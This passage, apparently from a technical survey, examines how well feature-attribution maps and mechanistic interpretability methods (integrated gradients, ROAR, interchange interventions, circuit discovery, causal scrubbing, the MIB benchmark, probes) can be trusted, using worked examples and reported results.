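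Ancona and colleagues saw something similar with a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle, and occlusion did not. When they removed pixels one by one in the order each method ranked them, occlusion's ranking had more effect at first, but integrated gradients' ranking had more after about 20 pixels. They suggest that no single pixel in the middle matters much, because its neighbours carry the same information.

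### Deletion, insertion and infidelity

The most common tests are based on removing pixels in order of their scores. Sarpong and Commey describe the two versions that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced for images. To produce a deletion curve, the researcher removes the highest-scoring parts first and plots the network's probability for the label as more of the image disappears. A small area under the curve is good because the probability fell quickly. To produce an insertion curve, the researcher starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring parts first, so a large area is good. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which the film-review example illustrated, apply the same idea at a single cut-off.

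All these tests use only the order of the scores. Infidelity, a measure from Yeh and colleagues, also uses their sizes. The researcher repeatedly subtracts a random amount *I* from the input, and calculates

infidelity = average of [*I*·φ − (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*))]²

where φ is the map and *I*·φ is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the amount subtracted from that feature. This sum is the fall in output that the map predicts, and the rest of the formula compares it with the actual fall. Lower is better.

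Suppose the researcher hides the crest, the reflection or both in the pond photograph, choosing each option equally often. The table gives the infidelity of four possible maps.

| Score for crest | Score for reflection | Error when one is hidden | Error when both are hidden | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 for the crest, 0 for the reflection | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 |
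| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 |

The best map gives each patch a score of one third. It is wrong about all three removals, but it is best because none of its errors is large. Scores of zero for both patches would have been perfect if the researcher had only hidden one patch at a time, as would any two scores that add up to 1 if the researcher had always hidden both. A reported infidelity therefore means little without the distribution of *I*.

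### Integrated gradients and the completeness axiom

Some researchers have tried to justify maps by proving that they have desirable properties. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients in response to a defect of plain gradients. If an output has risen from 0 to 1 and then levelled off, the gradient at the input is zero, and a gradient map will show that the feature doesn't matter. Integrated gradients instead starts from a baseline input *x*′, often a black image, and adds up the gradient along the straight line from there to *x*:

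φᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ (*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′)) d*t*

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′). This property is also called completeness, but it has little to do with completeness as Gilpin and colleagues use the term. It constrains only the scores' total and does not show that a map helps anyone anticipate the network's behaviour.

The bank's fraud network shows how different two maps can be while both satisfy the axiom. Its output was 0.1 + 0.1*a* + 0.1*b* + 0.6*ab*, and the blocked payment had a new device and a new recipient, for a score of 0.9. With a known device and a known recipient as the baseline, which scores 0.1, integrated gradients gives each feature 0.4, for the required total of 0.8. With a known device and a new recipient as the baseline, the device gets 0.7 and the recipient gets 0. Only this second map shows how much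 the score would have changed if the customer had used her old phone. Scores of 5 and −4.2 would also satisfy the axiom for the first baseline, though no sensible method would produce them.

Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is not a fault as long as researchers state which one they used, because different baselines can be used to answer different questions. This argument holds for the bank, but it is a weaker defence of the black image, which researchers often use out of habit. The formula multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so a black baseline always gives the cardinal's black face a score of zero, even if the network relies on it.

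### What complete maps cannot reveal

If an attribution method is both complete and linear, as integrated gradients and SHAP are, a positive score does not guarantee that increasing the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero does not guarantee that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, though people often read scores in these ways. Linear here means that when a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get if it were considered alone.

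For example, suppose two networks approve loans based only on income. Both give an approval probability of 0.1 at the baseline income and 0.6 at the applicant's income, so completeness requires both maps to give income a score of 0.5. But near the applicant's income, the probability rises with income in one network and falls in the other, so the applicant cannot tell from the map whether earning a little more would help.

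The theorem generalises this. Someone who sees only the map has to decide which of two behaviours a network shows near an input, for example rising or falling. Their chance of being right on the worst-case network for one behaviour and their chance on the worst-case network for the other add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. The proof constructs, for any local behaviour and any score, a network that has both, by adjusting what the network does far from the input. The proof requires a class of models flexible enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks do, and a baseline that includes values outside the input's neighbourhood.

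This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for randomly chosen models of the form *ax*ⁿ − *x*, which are far too simple for the theorem to apply, the sign of the score is wrong at least a quarter of the time under mild conditions. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used maps to guess whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They measured the right answers by varying each feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance on both tasks. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance. The image test was harsh because it treated each pixel as a separate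 feature, and a single pixel rarely matters much.

They advise deciding on the question first and then querying the model many times to answer it. For one feature and one applicant, this takes little compute and makes the map unnecessary. A map is more useful when nobody knows which of thousands of features to ask about, but the features it scores highly are only candidates for testing.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved, and checked by computer, that correlated features limit overall feature rankings, such as those based on the average size of each feature's SHAP scores. When features are correlated, no ranking can simultaneously reflect each trained model, stay the same when the model is retrained with a different random seed, and put every pair of features in order. (They call this last property completeness, a third meaning of the word.) In their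 survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. This instability is not an error in the maps, since retrained models can rely on different features. Averaging the scores over many models makes the ranking stable but leaves interchangeable features tied. Caraker and colleagues also wrongly describe Bilodeau's theorem as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, when the theorem is about methods that have both.

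### Unnatural inputs and retraining

Removal tests share a weakness with LIME because the altered photographs are unlike anything in the network's training data. If the output falls when the crest is removed, the crest may have mattered, or the network may be reacting unpredictably to the hole. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, and the accuracy of a standard classifier dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliarity of the images rather than the loss of information.

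Their remedy, called ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat for larger shares, up to 90%.

A map is judged better the faster accuracy falls as the features it ranks highest are removed. Hooker and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, using a ranking that deliberately put the useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, as it would for a good ranking, but with retraining it did not fall until all the useless features had been removed.

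They then tested 18 methods on three image datasets, training five networks for each condition. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network) were no better than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both compute gradients for 15 noisy copies of the image; SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients without squaring them, was worse than a single gradient map despite needing much more computation.

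Later experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images, gave similar results for integrated gradients. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports that the method did poorly on ROAR even though it satisfies completeness. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy after retraining stayed level until the 70% of pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest had been removed.

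ROAR also has problems, some of which Hooker and colleagues pointed out. It tests a retrained network rather than the one the map was meant to explain. If the map picks out the cardinal's crest and the researcher removes it, the new network can learn to use the reflection instead, and accuracy will not fall until both are gone. The result therefore depends on how much information about the label remains in the data, which is not quite the same as what the original network used.

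In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each image in a dataset of bird photographs, without using a network to choose which half. The retrained network was still 71% accurate when they removed scattered random pixels, which are easy to fill in from their neighbours, but only 28% accurate when they removed a single random rectangle, which can hide the whole bird. The rectangle would therefore score much better as an explanation, even though neither choice contains any information about a network.

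This suggested that a map's score could be improved without improving the map. Song and colleagues blurred existing maps with a standard filter that had no access to the image or the network, so it could not add information about the network and usually destroyed some. Yet blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets. It also improved the average score in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a variant of ROAR that removes pixels differently. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* had already reported one case in which smoothing a map brought its score level with those of the best methods.

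The bias towards blurry maps casts some doubt on the rankings in Hooker's study, but it probably doesn't explain all of them. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did well, although SmoothGrad combines the same number of noisy copies. A fair ROAR comparison would blur all the maps equally and include both random pixels and random rectangles as controls.

Evaluators can also avoid unnatural inputs by filling the holes with realistic content from a generative model, so that grass or sky replaces the bird. Sarpong and Commey note that the generative model then needs validating too. If it tends to paint a new bird into the hole, the output will barely change and the bird will seem not to matter.

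### Randomisation checks

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks that avoid removal. In the first, the researcher replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time or cumulatively through the network, and computes the map again. In the second, the researcher trains a network on data with shuffled labels, so it learns nothing true about the images. The map should change substantially in both cases. According to Sarpong and Commey, guided backpropagation and an older method called deconvolution failed, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad passed.

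Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, ran a related check that helps explain the failures. They computed maps for an image's correct label and for a random wrong label, then measured the similarity between the two, with 1 meaning identical. Guided backpropagation scored 0.98 and deconvolution 0.9999, compared with 0.61 for integrated gradients. The two failing methods mostly trace outlines in the image, which makes their maps look sensible. Both methods also placed their highest score on the labelled object more often than integrated gradients did.

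It is less clear how to decide whether a map has changed enough. *A Note about* (2018) replies that integrated gradients appeared insensitive to the weights only because Adebayo and colleagues compared maps by visual similarity and rank correlation. It explicitly does not claim that the maps are trustworthy. A plausible reason for the confusion is that integrated gradients multiplies by the pixel values, so the outline of the bird can remain visible even when the gradients are noise. Sarpong and Commey now list the method as passing both checks, but stress that the results depend on the implementation, the network and the dataset.

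Passing both checks does little to show that a map explains the network. A pattern of dots generated from a checksum of the network's weights explains nothing, but it would pass both because it would change completely whenever the weights did.

### Whether the metrics rank methods alike

Salience maps generally don't match measured sensitivity. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that one faithfulness metric ranked highest was often ranked lowest by another. The maps also disagree with each other. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks, and the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

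More recently, Kavak and Wachinger tested whether integrated gradients improves when a generative model supplies the baseline and a curved path from it to the image, as several papers had proposed. They compared 15 methods on nine metrics, using three image datasets and two types of classifier. Five of the metrics concern faithfulness, three measure whether the map falls on the labelled object, and one is the wrong-label check described above.

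The published averages can also be used to compare the metrics. Thirteen versions of the methods were tested in all six combinations of dataset and classifier. Deletion and insertion rank them similarly, with a rank correlation of about 0.78. There are exceptions, such as maps of the absolute size of the gradient, which came last on deletion and sixth on insertion. Another metric, "monotonicity correlation", relates the scores to changes in output as the researchers alter successive groups of pixels. It and deletion are both supposed to measure faithfulness, but their rankings are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of about 0.08. The gradient multiplied by the input came eighth on deletion and first on monotonicity correlation.

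The method that averages integrated gradients over 16 baselines of random noise, with straight paths and no generative model, came first on seven of the nine metrics. This agreement across metrics is better evidence than a win on any single one. However, the method was still not very accurate in absolute terms. One metric, close to sensitivity-*n*, measures the correlation between summed scores and falls in output for random sets of pixels. The method averaged 0.21 on it, and none of the others exceeded 0.08.

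The study also found that the baseline matters more than the path. Changing from a black baseline to a single noise image roughly halved the area under the deletion curve, from 0.264 to 0.127. Straightening the curved paths did not consistently make the maps worse, and for one of the two generative models it usually improved them. Part of the advantage of noise may come from the test itself, because Kavak and Wachinger filled deleted pixels with the average colour of the training images, which noise centred on mid-grey matches more closely than black does. Hooker's results also cast doubt on their claim that this filling avoids unnatural inputs, since the classifier whose accuracy fell to 0.5% was tested on images filled in the same way.

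Tables of numbers allow a more direct test, because researchers can generate the data from a formula and work out which features ought to matter. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) did this for three artificial tasks with 20 features each, of which only five or six affected the answer. The paper's own method, which filters out directions in which the gradient seldom varies across the training data, had the highest rank correlation with the true scores on all three tasks. On a task with interacting features, its correlation was 0.53, against 0.47 for SHAP and 0.23 for LIME. On a linear task, LIME nearly matched it, at 0.70 against 0.71.

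The methods ranked differently on real data. Katakam ran ROAR on census records, where integrated gradients came first and the new method came last of five, and on credit card records, where LIME came first and the new method third. The differences were under 3%, so ROAR could hardly separate the methods. Katakam points out that ROAR was scoring an overall ranking of features, while the artificial tasks scored explanations of single predictions. The artificial tasks are also limited because their true scores come from the formula that generated the data, not from the trained network, which got 8% to 16% of the test cases wrong. Katakam left those cases out, but a network can give the right answer while using a feature that the formula ignores, and an accurate map of that network would score lower.

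Sarpong and Commey trace most disagreements between maps to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which baseline to use, which path to follow, how to alter the input, and what total the scores must preserve. In their view, a disagreement between two methods is evidence about the network only if the methods share these choices. They propose a ten-item checklist for papers that use such maps, which includes the baseline, the result of a randomisation check, and at least one metric each for faithfulness and stability. One faithfulness metric is probably too few, because deletion and monotonicity correlation are so weakly related that an author could follow the checklist and still report only the more favourable of the two.

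## Whether a proposed internal mechanism survives intervention

The bank's two candidate networks give the same score as each other for every valid payment, but only one of them adds the two features together as an intermediate step. Someone who can edit the networks' activations can look for a place that seems to hold the total, write a different total there, and check whether the score changes to match. Most tests of claims about the steps inside a network work this way. They change the network's activations rather than its input, which is what the removal tests for salience maps change.

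### Interchange interventions

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. Suppose a researcher thinks that the network first stores *a* + *b* at a certain location and then adds *c*. An interchange intervention tests this as follows:

1. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and save the activations at that location.
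2. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), but overwrite the location with the saved activations and let the later layers compute as usual.
3. Compare the output with the one that the hypothesis predicts, which is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

Without the swap, the output would be 6. It would be 9 if the location held only *a*, and 15 if it held the sum of all three numbers. An output of 12 rules out those alternatives, but it is also what we would see if the location held *b* + *c*, because 1 + 5 + 6 is 12 as well. Saving the activations from (4, 5, 9) instead would settle the matter, since *a* + *b* still predicts 12 but *b* + *c* now predicts 15. Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

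IIA = (swaps after which the network's output matches the prediction) / (all swaps tried)

Swapping activations between inputs is a stricter test than checking whether a classifier can read *a* + *b* from the activations, because a network can contain information that it never uses. It is also stricter than comparing outputs. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a toy network that gives the right answer for all four combinations of its two true-or-false inputs. The hypothesis about how it works has two internal variables, and each can be tested with 16 swaps. Six of the 32 swaps gave a different output from the one the hypothesis predicted, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 81.25%. Further training raised the IIA to 100% without changing any of the network's ordinary answers.

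A network may not store a variable in a separate group of units. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), therefore looks for directions, which are weighted combinations of units, and swaps activations only along those. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger used DAS to run the addition example on a real network. They trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019, until it could add three numbers between 1 and 10 perfectly. Up to layer 4, they could find each number separately, and by layer 11 they could find only the total. In the layers between, *a* + *b* fitted better than the other two pairs, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, but no partial sum accounted for the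 results of all the swaps. They concluded that the network handles different inputs in different ways, and got better results by letting different hypotheses apply to different inputs.

The hypothesis that the network had already stored the total had perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at every layer, even the early ones where no addition had happened. This was because Pîslar and colleagues swapped 256 directions at once, which was enough to carry over all the network's information about the three numbers. The network then outputs their total, 15, whether or not it had already added them at that layer. A perfect IIA can therefore be very weak evidence for a hypothesis whose prediction is easy to satisfy. Pîslar and colleagues make the same point about a hypothesis with no internal steps, which is always faithful because it includes no claim about how the network reaches its answer.

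### Circuits

In a language model such as GPT-2, each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one word to another, and an MLP block, which processes each word's information separately. A circuit is a subset of these components, and often of the connections between them, that researchers believe produces a particular behaviour.

The best-known example is GPT-2 small's completion of sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The model rates the correct name, here "Mary", as more likely than the repeated name in 99.3% of such sentences. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others direct attention away from the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name.

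To test what the circuit can do alone, Wang and colleagues had to switch off the other heads. Setting those heads' outputs to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the heads' average output. They instead replaced each output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which preserves information about the grammar but not about which name is repeated.

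Researchers usually score the result on a scale between the whole network and a run with every component replaced. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define the faithfulness of a circuit *C* in a network *N* as

*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

where *m* measures performance, here how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the wrong one, and ∅ is the fully corrupted run. If the preference is 3.5 for the whole network, −0.5 for the corrupted run and 2.7 for the circuit, faithfulness is 3.2/4, or 0.8.

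This score mainly measures sufficiency, which is only one of the properties that a good circuit should have.

| Property | What it means | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The circuit can produce the behaviour alone | Replace everything outside the circuit and measure the performance that remains |
| Necessity | The network needs the circuit | Replace the circuit and measure the performance lost |
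| Completeness | The circuit includes every part that the network uses for the behaviour | Remove the same parts from the circuit and from the whole network, and check that both suffer equally |
| Minimality | The circuit has no idle parts | Remove each part, alone and together with others, and check that this lowers performance in at least one case |

Tests of faithfulness and completeness can disagree when a network has redundant components, as GPT-2 does. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads that copy the right name only when the usual "name mover" heads are missing. A circuit without the backups can have a faithfulness of 1. But if a researcher removes the name movers from both the circuit and the network, the circuit fails while the network still works, so the circuit is incomplete (a fourth meaning of the term). The experiment also makes the name movers look unnecessary, although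 they normally copy the name.

The 26-head circuit did much better on these criteria than a simpler circuit that was also faithful, but it failed the hardest tests. Such shortcomings seem to be typical. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it usually explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. They advise comparing every circuit with random sets of components of the same size.

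### Causal scrubbing

A circuit is the set of parts that matter, but an explanation usually also includes a claim about what each part computes. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI-safety laboratory Redwood Research, tests both claims together by making every replacement of internal activations that should not harm the network's performance if the explanation is right.

One of its examples is a network that receives three numbers and, according to the hypothesis, checks whether either of the first two is above 3. Part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the results. Part C is irrelevant. To scrub the network:

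1. Pick an input at random, say (5, 6, 7).
2. Start from the output and work backwards. For each part that matters, pick another random input that should give that part the same value. For A, (8, 0, 4) will do, because 8 is also above 3.
3. Do the same for whatever feeds into that part. A should depend only on the first number, so the second and third numbers that reach it can come from any input at all.
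4. Give irrelevant parts, such as C, their activations from a random input.
5. Compute the output from this patchwork, repeat the process many times, and compare the average performance with that of the untouched network.

An interchange intervention tests whether the output changes in a predicted way, whereas scrubbing tests whether performance stays the same. Geiger (2025) shows that a single mathematical framework can describe both methods and circuit analysis.

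Redwood Research first tried scrubbing on a small network that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The hypothesis named three important heads and what they check. It recovered 88% of the network's performance when details were added about how two of the heads work, 84% with details about the third head instead, and 72% with both sets of details, where 0% is the performance with shuffled labels. The 72% is respectable because the full version combined activations from as many as 51 inputs in a single run, but the shortfall means that something in the explanation was wrong or missing.

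The other test concerned induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence by finding the last occurrence of the current word and copying what followed it. The simple account of these heads recovered only 35% of performance, but the figure rose to 86% after the researchers allowed information to travel along several more paths. Some of that rise would be expected from adding any paths, because scrubbing does not disrupt paths that the hypothesis permits. A hypothesis that everything matters would score 100%, so scrubbing scores are informative only alongside a measure of how much the hypothesis rules out.

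Redwood Research also identified ways a false hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing. If two features always occur together in the data, scrubbing cannot distinguish a part that detects one from a part that detects the other. An incomplete hypothesis can also score too high if it omits parts that worsen the network's performance. In the names task, for example, some of GPT-2's attention heads lower the score it gives the correct name.

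Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote that the project's main contribution was its negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research. He suspected that one reason few others had adopted the method was that "it makes your explanations look bad". Another researcher replied that scrubbing had confirmed explanations of tiny networks that do modular arithmetic. Shlegeris thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of anything larger.

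### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Until 2025, most researchers tested new methods on tasks they chose themselves and scored the results in their own way. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare methods on equal terms. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding variables such as *a* + *b*. Both use the names task, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The variables track adds questions about cities. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, all much smaller than today's leading systems.

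In MIB's circuits track, each method must supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections upwards. This follows the advice of Gilpin's group to judge a method along a whole curve. MIB summarises the faithfulness curve with two measures. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, which is larger when the circuits perform well. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and it approaches its best value, 0, as the circuits' performance gets closer to the network's.

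The most direct way to find a circuit is to replace the signal on one connection at a time and measure the effect, but this takes a separate run for every connection. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each change in signal by the gradient. EAP-IG improves the estimate by averaging the gradient over several steps, as integrated gradients does for pixels. Mueller and colleagues also trained a network to contain a known circuit and scored how well each method ranked the circuit's connections above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

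| Method | Recovery of known circuit (higher is better) | CMD, names, GPT-2 | CMD, names, Qwen | CMD, hard science questions, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| One connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |
| EAP, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| EAP, values from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG (inputs), values from another input | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

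This version of EAP-IG was the best method overall. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark favours methods that search by inserting values from another input, because it scores circuits the same way. This matters because EAP with average values recovered the known circuit better than EAP-IG did, despite much worse CMD scores elsewhere. Replacing one connection at a time had the best CMD on GPT-2 but did worse than random choice at finding the known circuit, possibly because it is so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples. The comparison is rough because these results come from different networks, but a low CMD evidently does not guarantee that a method has found the right connections.

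The variables track uses interchange interventions for most tasks. For addition, the proposed variable is the carried 1. If a researcher takes the "no carry" value from 30 + 47 and inserts it while the model adds 17 and 25, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. DAS did best overall, as expected, since it was the only method that used the hypothesis to learn its directions. For multiple-choice questions on Llama, its IIA averaged 94% across layers for the answer and 77% for the answer's position in the list. For the carried 1, it averaged only 54% on Llama and 31% on Gemma, which was no better than chance. These scores do not show whether the models don't carry at all or represent carrying in a form that DAS cannot find.

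Sparse autoencoders rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. These features were no better than the network's ordinary units. On Llama, for instance, features averaged 38% for the carried 1, compared with 47% for units.

Later in 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on the benchmark. Three teams submitted eight circuit methods, and a fourth submitted two variable methods (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). Nikankin and colleagues had especially strong CMD scores, including 0.01 for names with Qwen. They repeatedly resampled the training examples and discarded connections that helped in some samples and hurt in others. But their method did worse than plain EAP on multiple-choice questions with Llama, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.09.

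Mondorf and colleagues achieved the highest CPR by averaging the scores of four existing methods. Their CPR for names on GPT-2 was 2.43, so on average across all sizes, their circuits preferred the right name about 2.4 times as strongly as the whole network did. Such circuits may be useful for finding which parts help with a task, but they are a poor description of the network. The same method had a CMD of 0.03. It is mathematically impossible for the same circuits to have both scores, so the two scores must describe different circuits.

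In the variables track, the fourth team added non-linear functions to DAS. Its average accuracy on Llama rose from 58% to 70% for a city's country and from 75% to 84% for its continent, but did not improve for the carried 1.

### When the wrong mechanism passes

Arad and colleagues are cautious about the gains from non-linear methods. They cite Sutter and colleagues, who showed that a sufficiently flexible method can find almost any variable, even one the network does not have. Suppose a network's activations record the digits 7 and 5 but nothing about carrying. A flexible function can compute the carried 1 from the digits, then alter the activations in whatever way produces the predicted answer. The swaps succeed even though the function, rather than the network, computed the carry. DAS is less prone to this because it can only rotate the activations. In the competition, a simpler non-linear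 method did about as well as the more flexible one, which is mildly reassuring, but Arad and colleagues still want further controls.

The method of replacement also affects the score. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-tested the 26-head circuit and got different results depending on whether it replaced whole components or single connections, and whether it used averages or values from random sentences. Random values gave lower scores, and some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Suppose a head outside the circuit outputs +1 for half the sentences and −1 for the rest. Replacing its output with the average, 0, can leave later components unaffected, but a random value will often cause errors in them. Redwood Research prefers random values because the network actually produces them, whereas it may never produce the average. This is a good argument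 if the claim is that a head carries no relevant information. But researchers who had started with a different method might have found a different circuit and inferred a different algorithm.

Circuits also depend on the examples used to find them. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples with equivalent ones, or paraphrasing the prompts, can produce a substantially different circuit. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit that EAP found in GPT-2 using sentences with two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. Because the circuit contained only 5% of the connections and was hardly faithful even on the original sentences, this result is better evidence about small EAP circuits than about circuits in general.

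A more basic problem is that several explanations can pass these tests perfectly. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) lists and tests every candidate explanation for a network. It found multiple circuits with no error, multiple interpretations of the same circuit, multiple algorithms with an IIA of 1, and multiple sets of directions that matched the same algorithm equally well. Some of this is harmless, because a network that computes something twice really does have two sufficient circuits. But incompatible algorithms cannot all correctly describe how the network reaches its answer.

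Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two papers that studied the same model on the same mathematical task and proposed mutually inconsistent mechanisms, both apparently valid. They suggest choosing between such explanations by their simplicity, their success on data not used to construct them, and how hard they are to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if any small change makes it less accurate or more complicated without a large enough benefit in return. All three criteria are sensible, but success on new data is the most convincing because researchers can disagree about which of two algorithms is simpler.

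### Attribution graphs

Even a correct circuit can be hard to understand, because one attention head or MLP block may do many things. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which describe a model's response to one prompt in terms of smaller features. As Barez and colleagues explain, the method first builds a replacement model that keeps the original attention heads but swaps the MLP blocks for cross-layer transcoders. These are trained to reproduce the blocks' outputs using a small number of active features, each of which can write to its own layer and later ones.

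The graph has a node for each active feature and an edge for each direct influence. To calculate an edge's weight, the method multiplies the first feature's activation by how strongly its output pushes the second feature towards activating, and adds up the results for all the layers the first feature writes to. The calculation holds each head's attention pattern fixed, so a graph can show what information a head passed on without explaining why the head attended to that position.

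The graph describes the replacement, so it can be wrong about the original in the same way as any other proxy. Barez and colleagues recommend measuring how much performance survives the replacement:

loss recovery = (*L*(replaced) − *L*(ablated)) / (*L*(original) − *L*(ablated))

Here *L* is the model's average prediction error, and "ablated" means the researcher removed the activations instead of reconstructing them. If the error is 2.0 for the original model, 6.0 after ablation and 2.4 with the replacement, loss recovery is 0.9. A related measure is the share of variation in the original activations that the reconstruction misses.

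A more demanding check is to return to the original model, suppress or alter the features with high importance in the graph, and measure how much the output changes. Barez and colleagues score this by correlating each feature's assigned importance with its measured effect and, when the two are on the same scale, by averaging the difference between them. If a graph attributes an answer mainly to one feature, but removing that feature from the original model leaves the answer unchanged, either the graph is wrong or the model has another way to produce the answer.

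## What a layer, a unit or a direction represents

Researchers can also study what information a network contains, usually by testing how well part of it performs a new task. Gilpin and colleagues divide this work by whether the part is a whole layer, a single unit or a direction. Success shows that the part's activations contain information relevant to the task, but the network may never use that information.

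### Reusing a layer for a new task

Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, used OverFeat, a network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object, to tell apart 200 species of bird. They ran each photograph through the network, without changing its weights, and kept the 4,096 activations of one late layer. They then trained a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted activations, to predict the species. The classifier was right 53.3% of the time, or 61.8% with extra training images made by cropping and rotating the originals. A similar classifier using hand-designed measurements of pattern and colour got 17.3%, and guessing would get about 0.5%.

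Gilpin and colleagues overstate the results when they write that such classifiers beat the best existing systems on every task, including locating objects. Without the extra images, the classifier did worse than the best specialised methods on both birds (56.8%) and indoor scenes (58.4% against 64.0%). For locating objects, Razavian and colleagues quoted another group's result instead of running an experiment. The bird result is still good evidence that the layer contains a lot of detail about birds' appearance, because a linear classifier can compute little by itself.

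### Probes and control tasks

A classifier that researchers train to find out what activations contain is called a probe. Because the probe learns from labelled examples, a high score may partly reflect what the probe has learned and not what the network represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this problem using ELMo, a language model from 2018, and 45 part-of-speech tags, such as "plural noun". For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag. If "cat" draws tag 17, it has tag 17 in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. They then calculated

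selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the random tags

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo's first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With 1,000 hidden units, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| With 10 hidden units, first layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear, ELMo's second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

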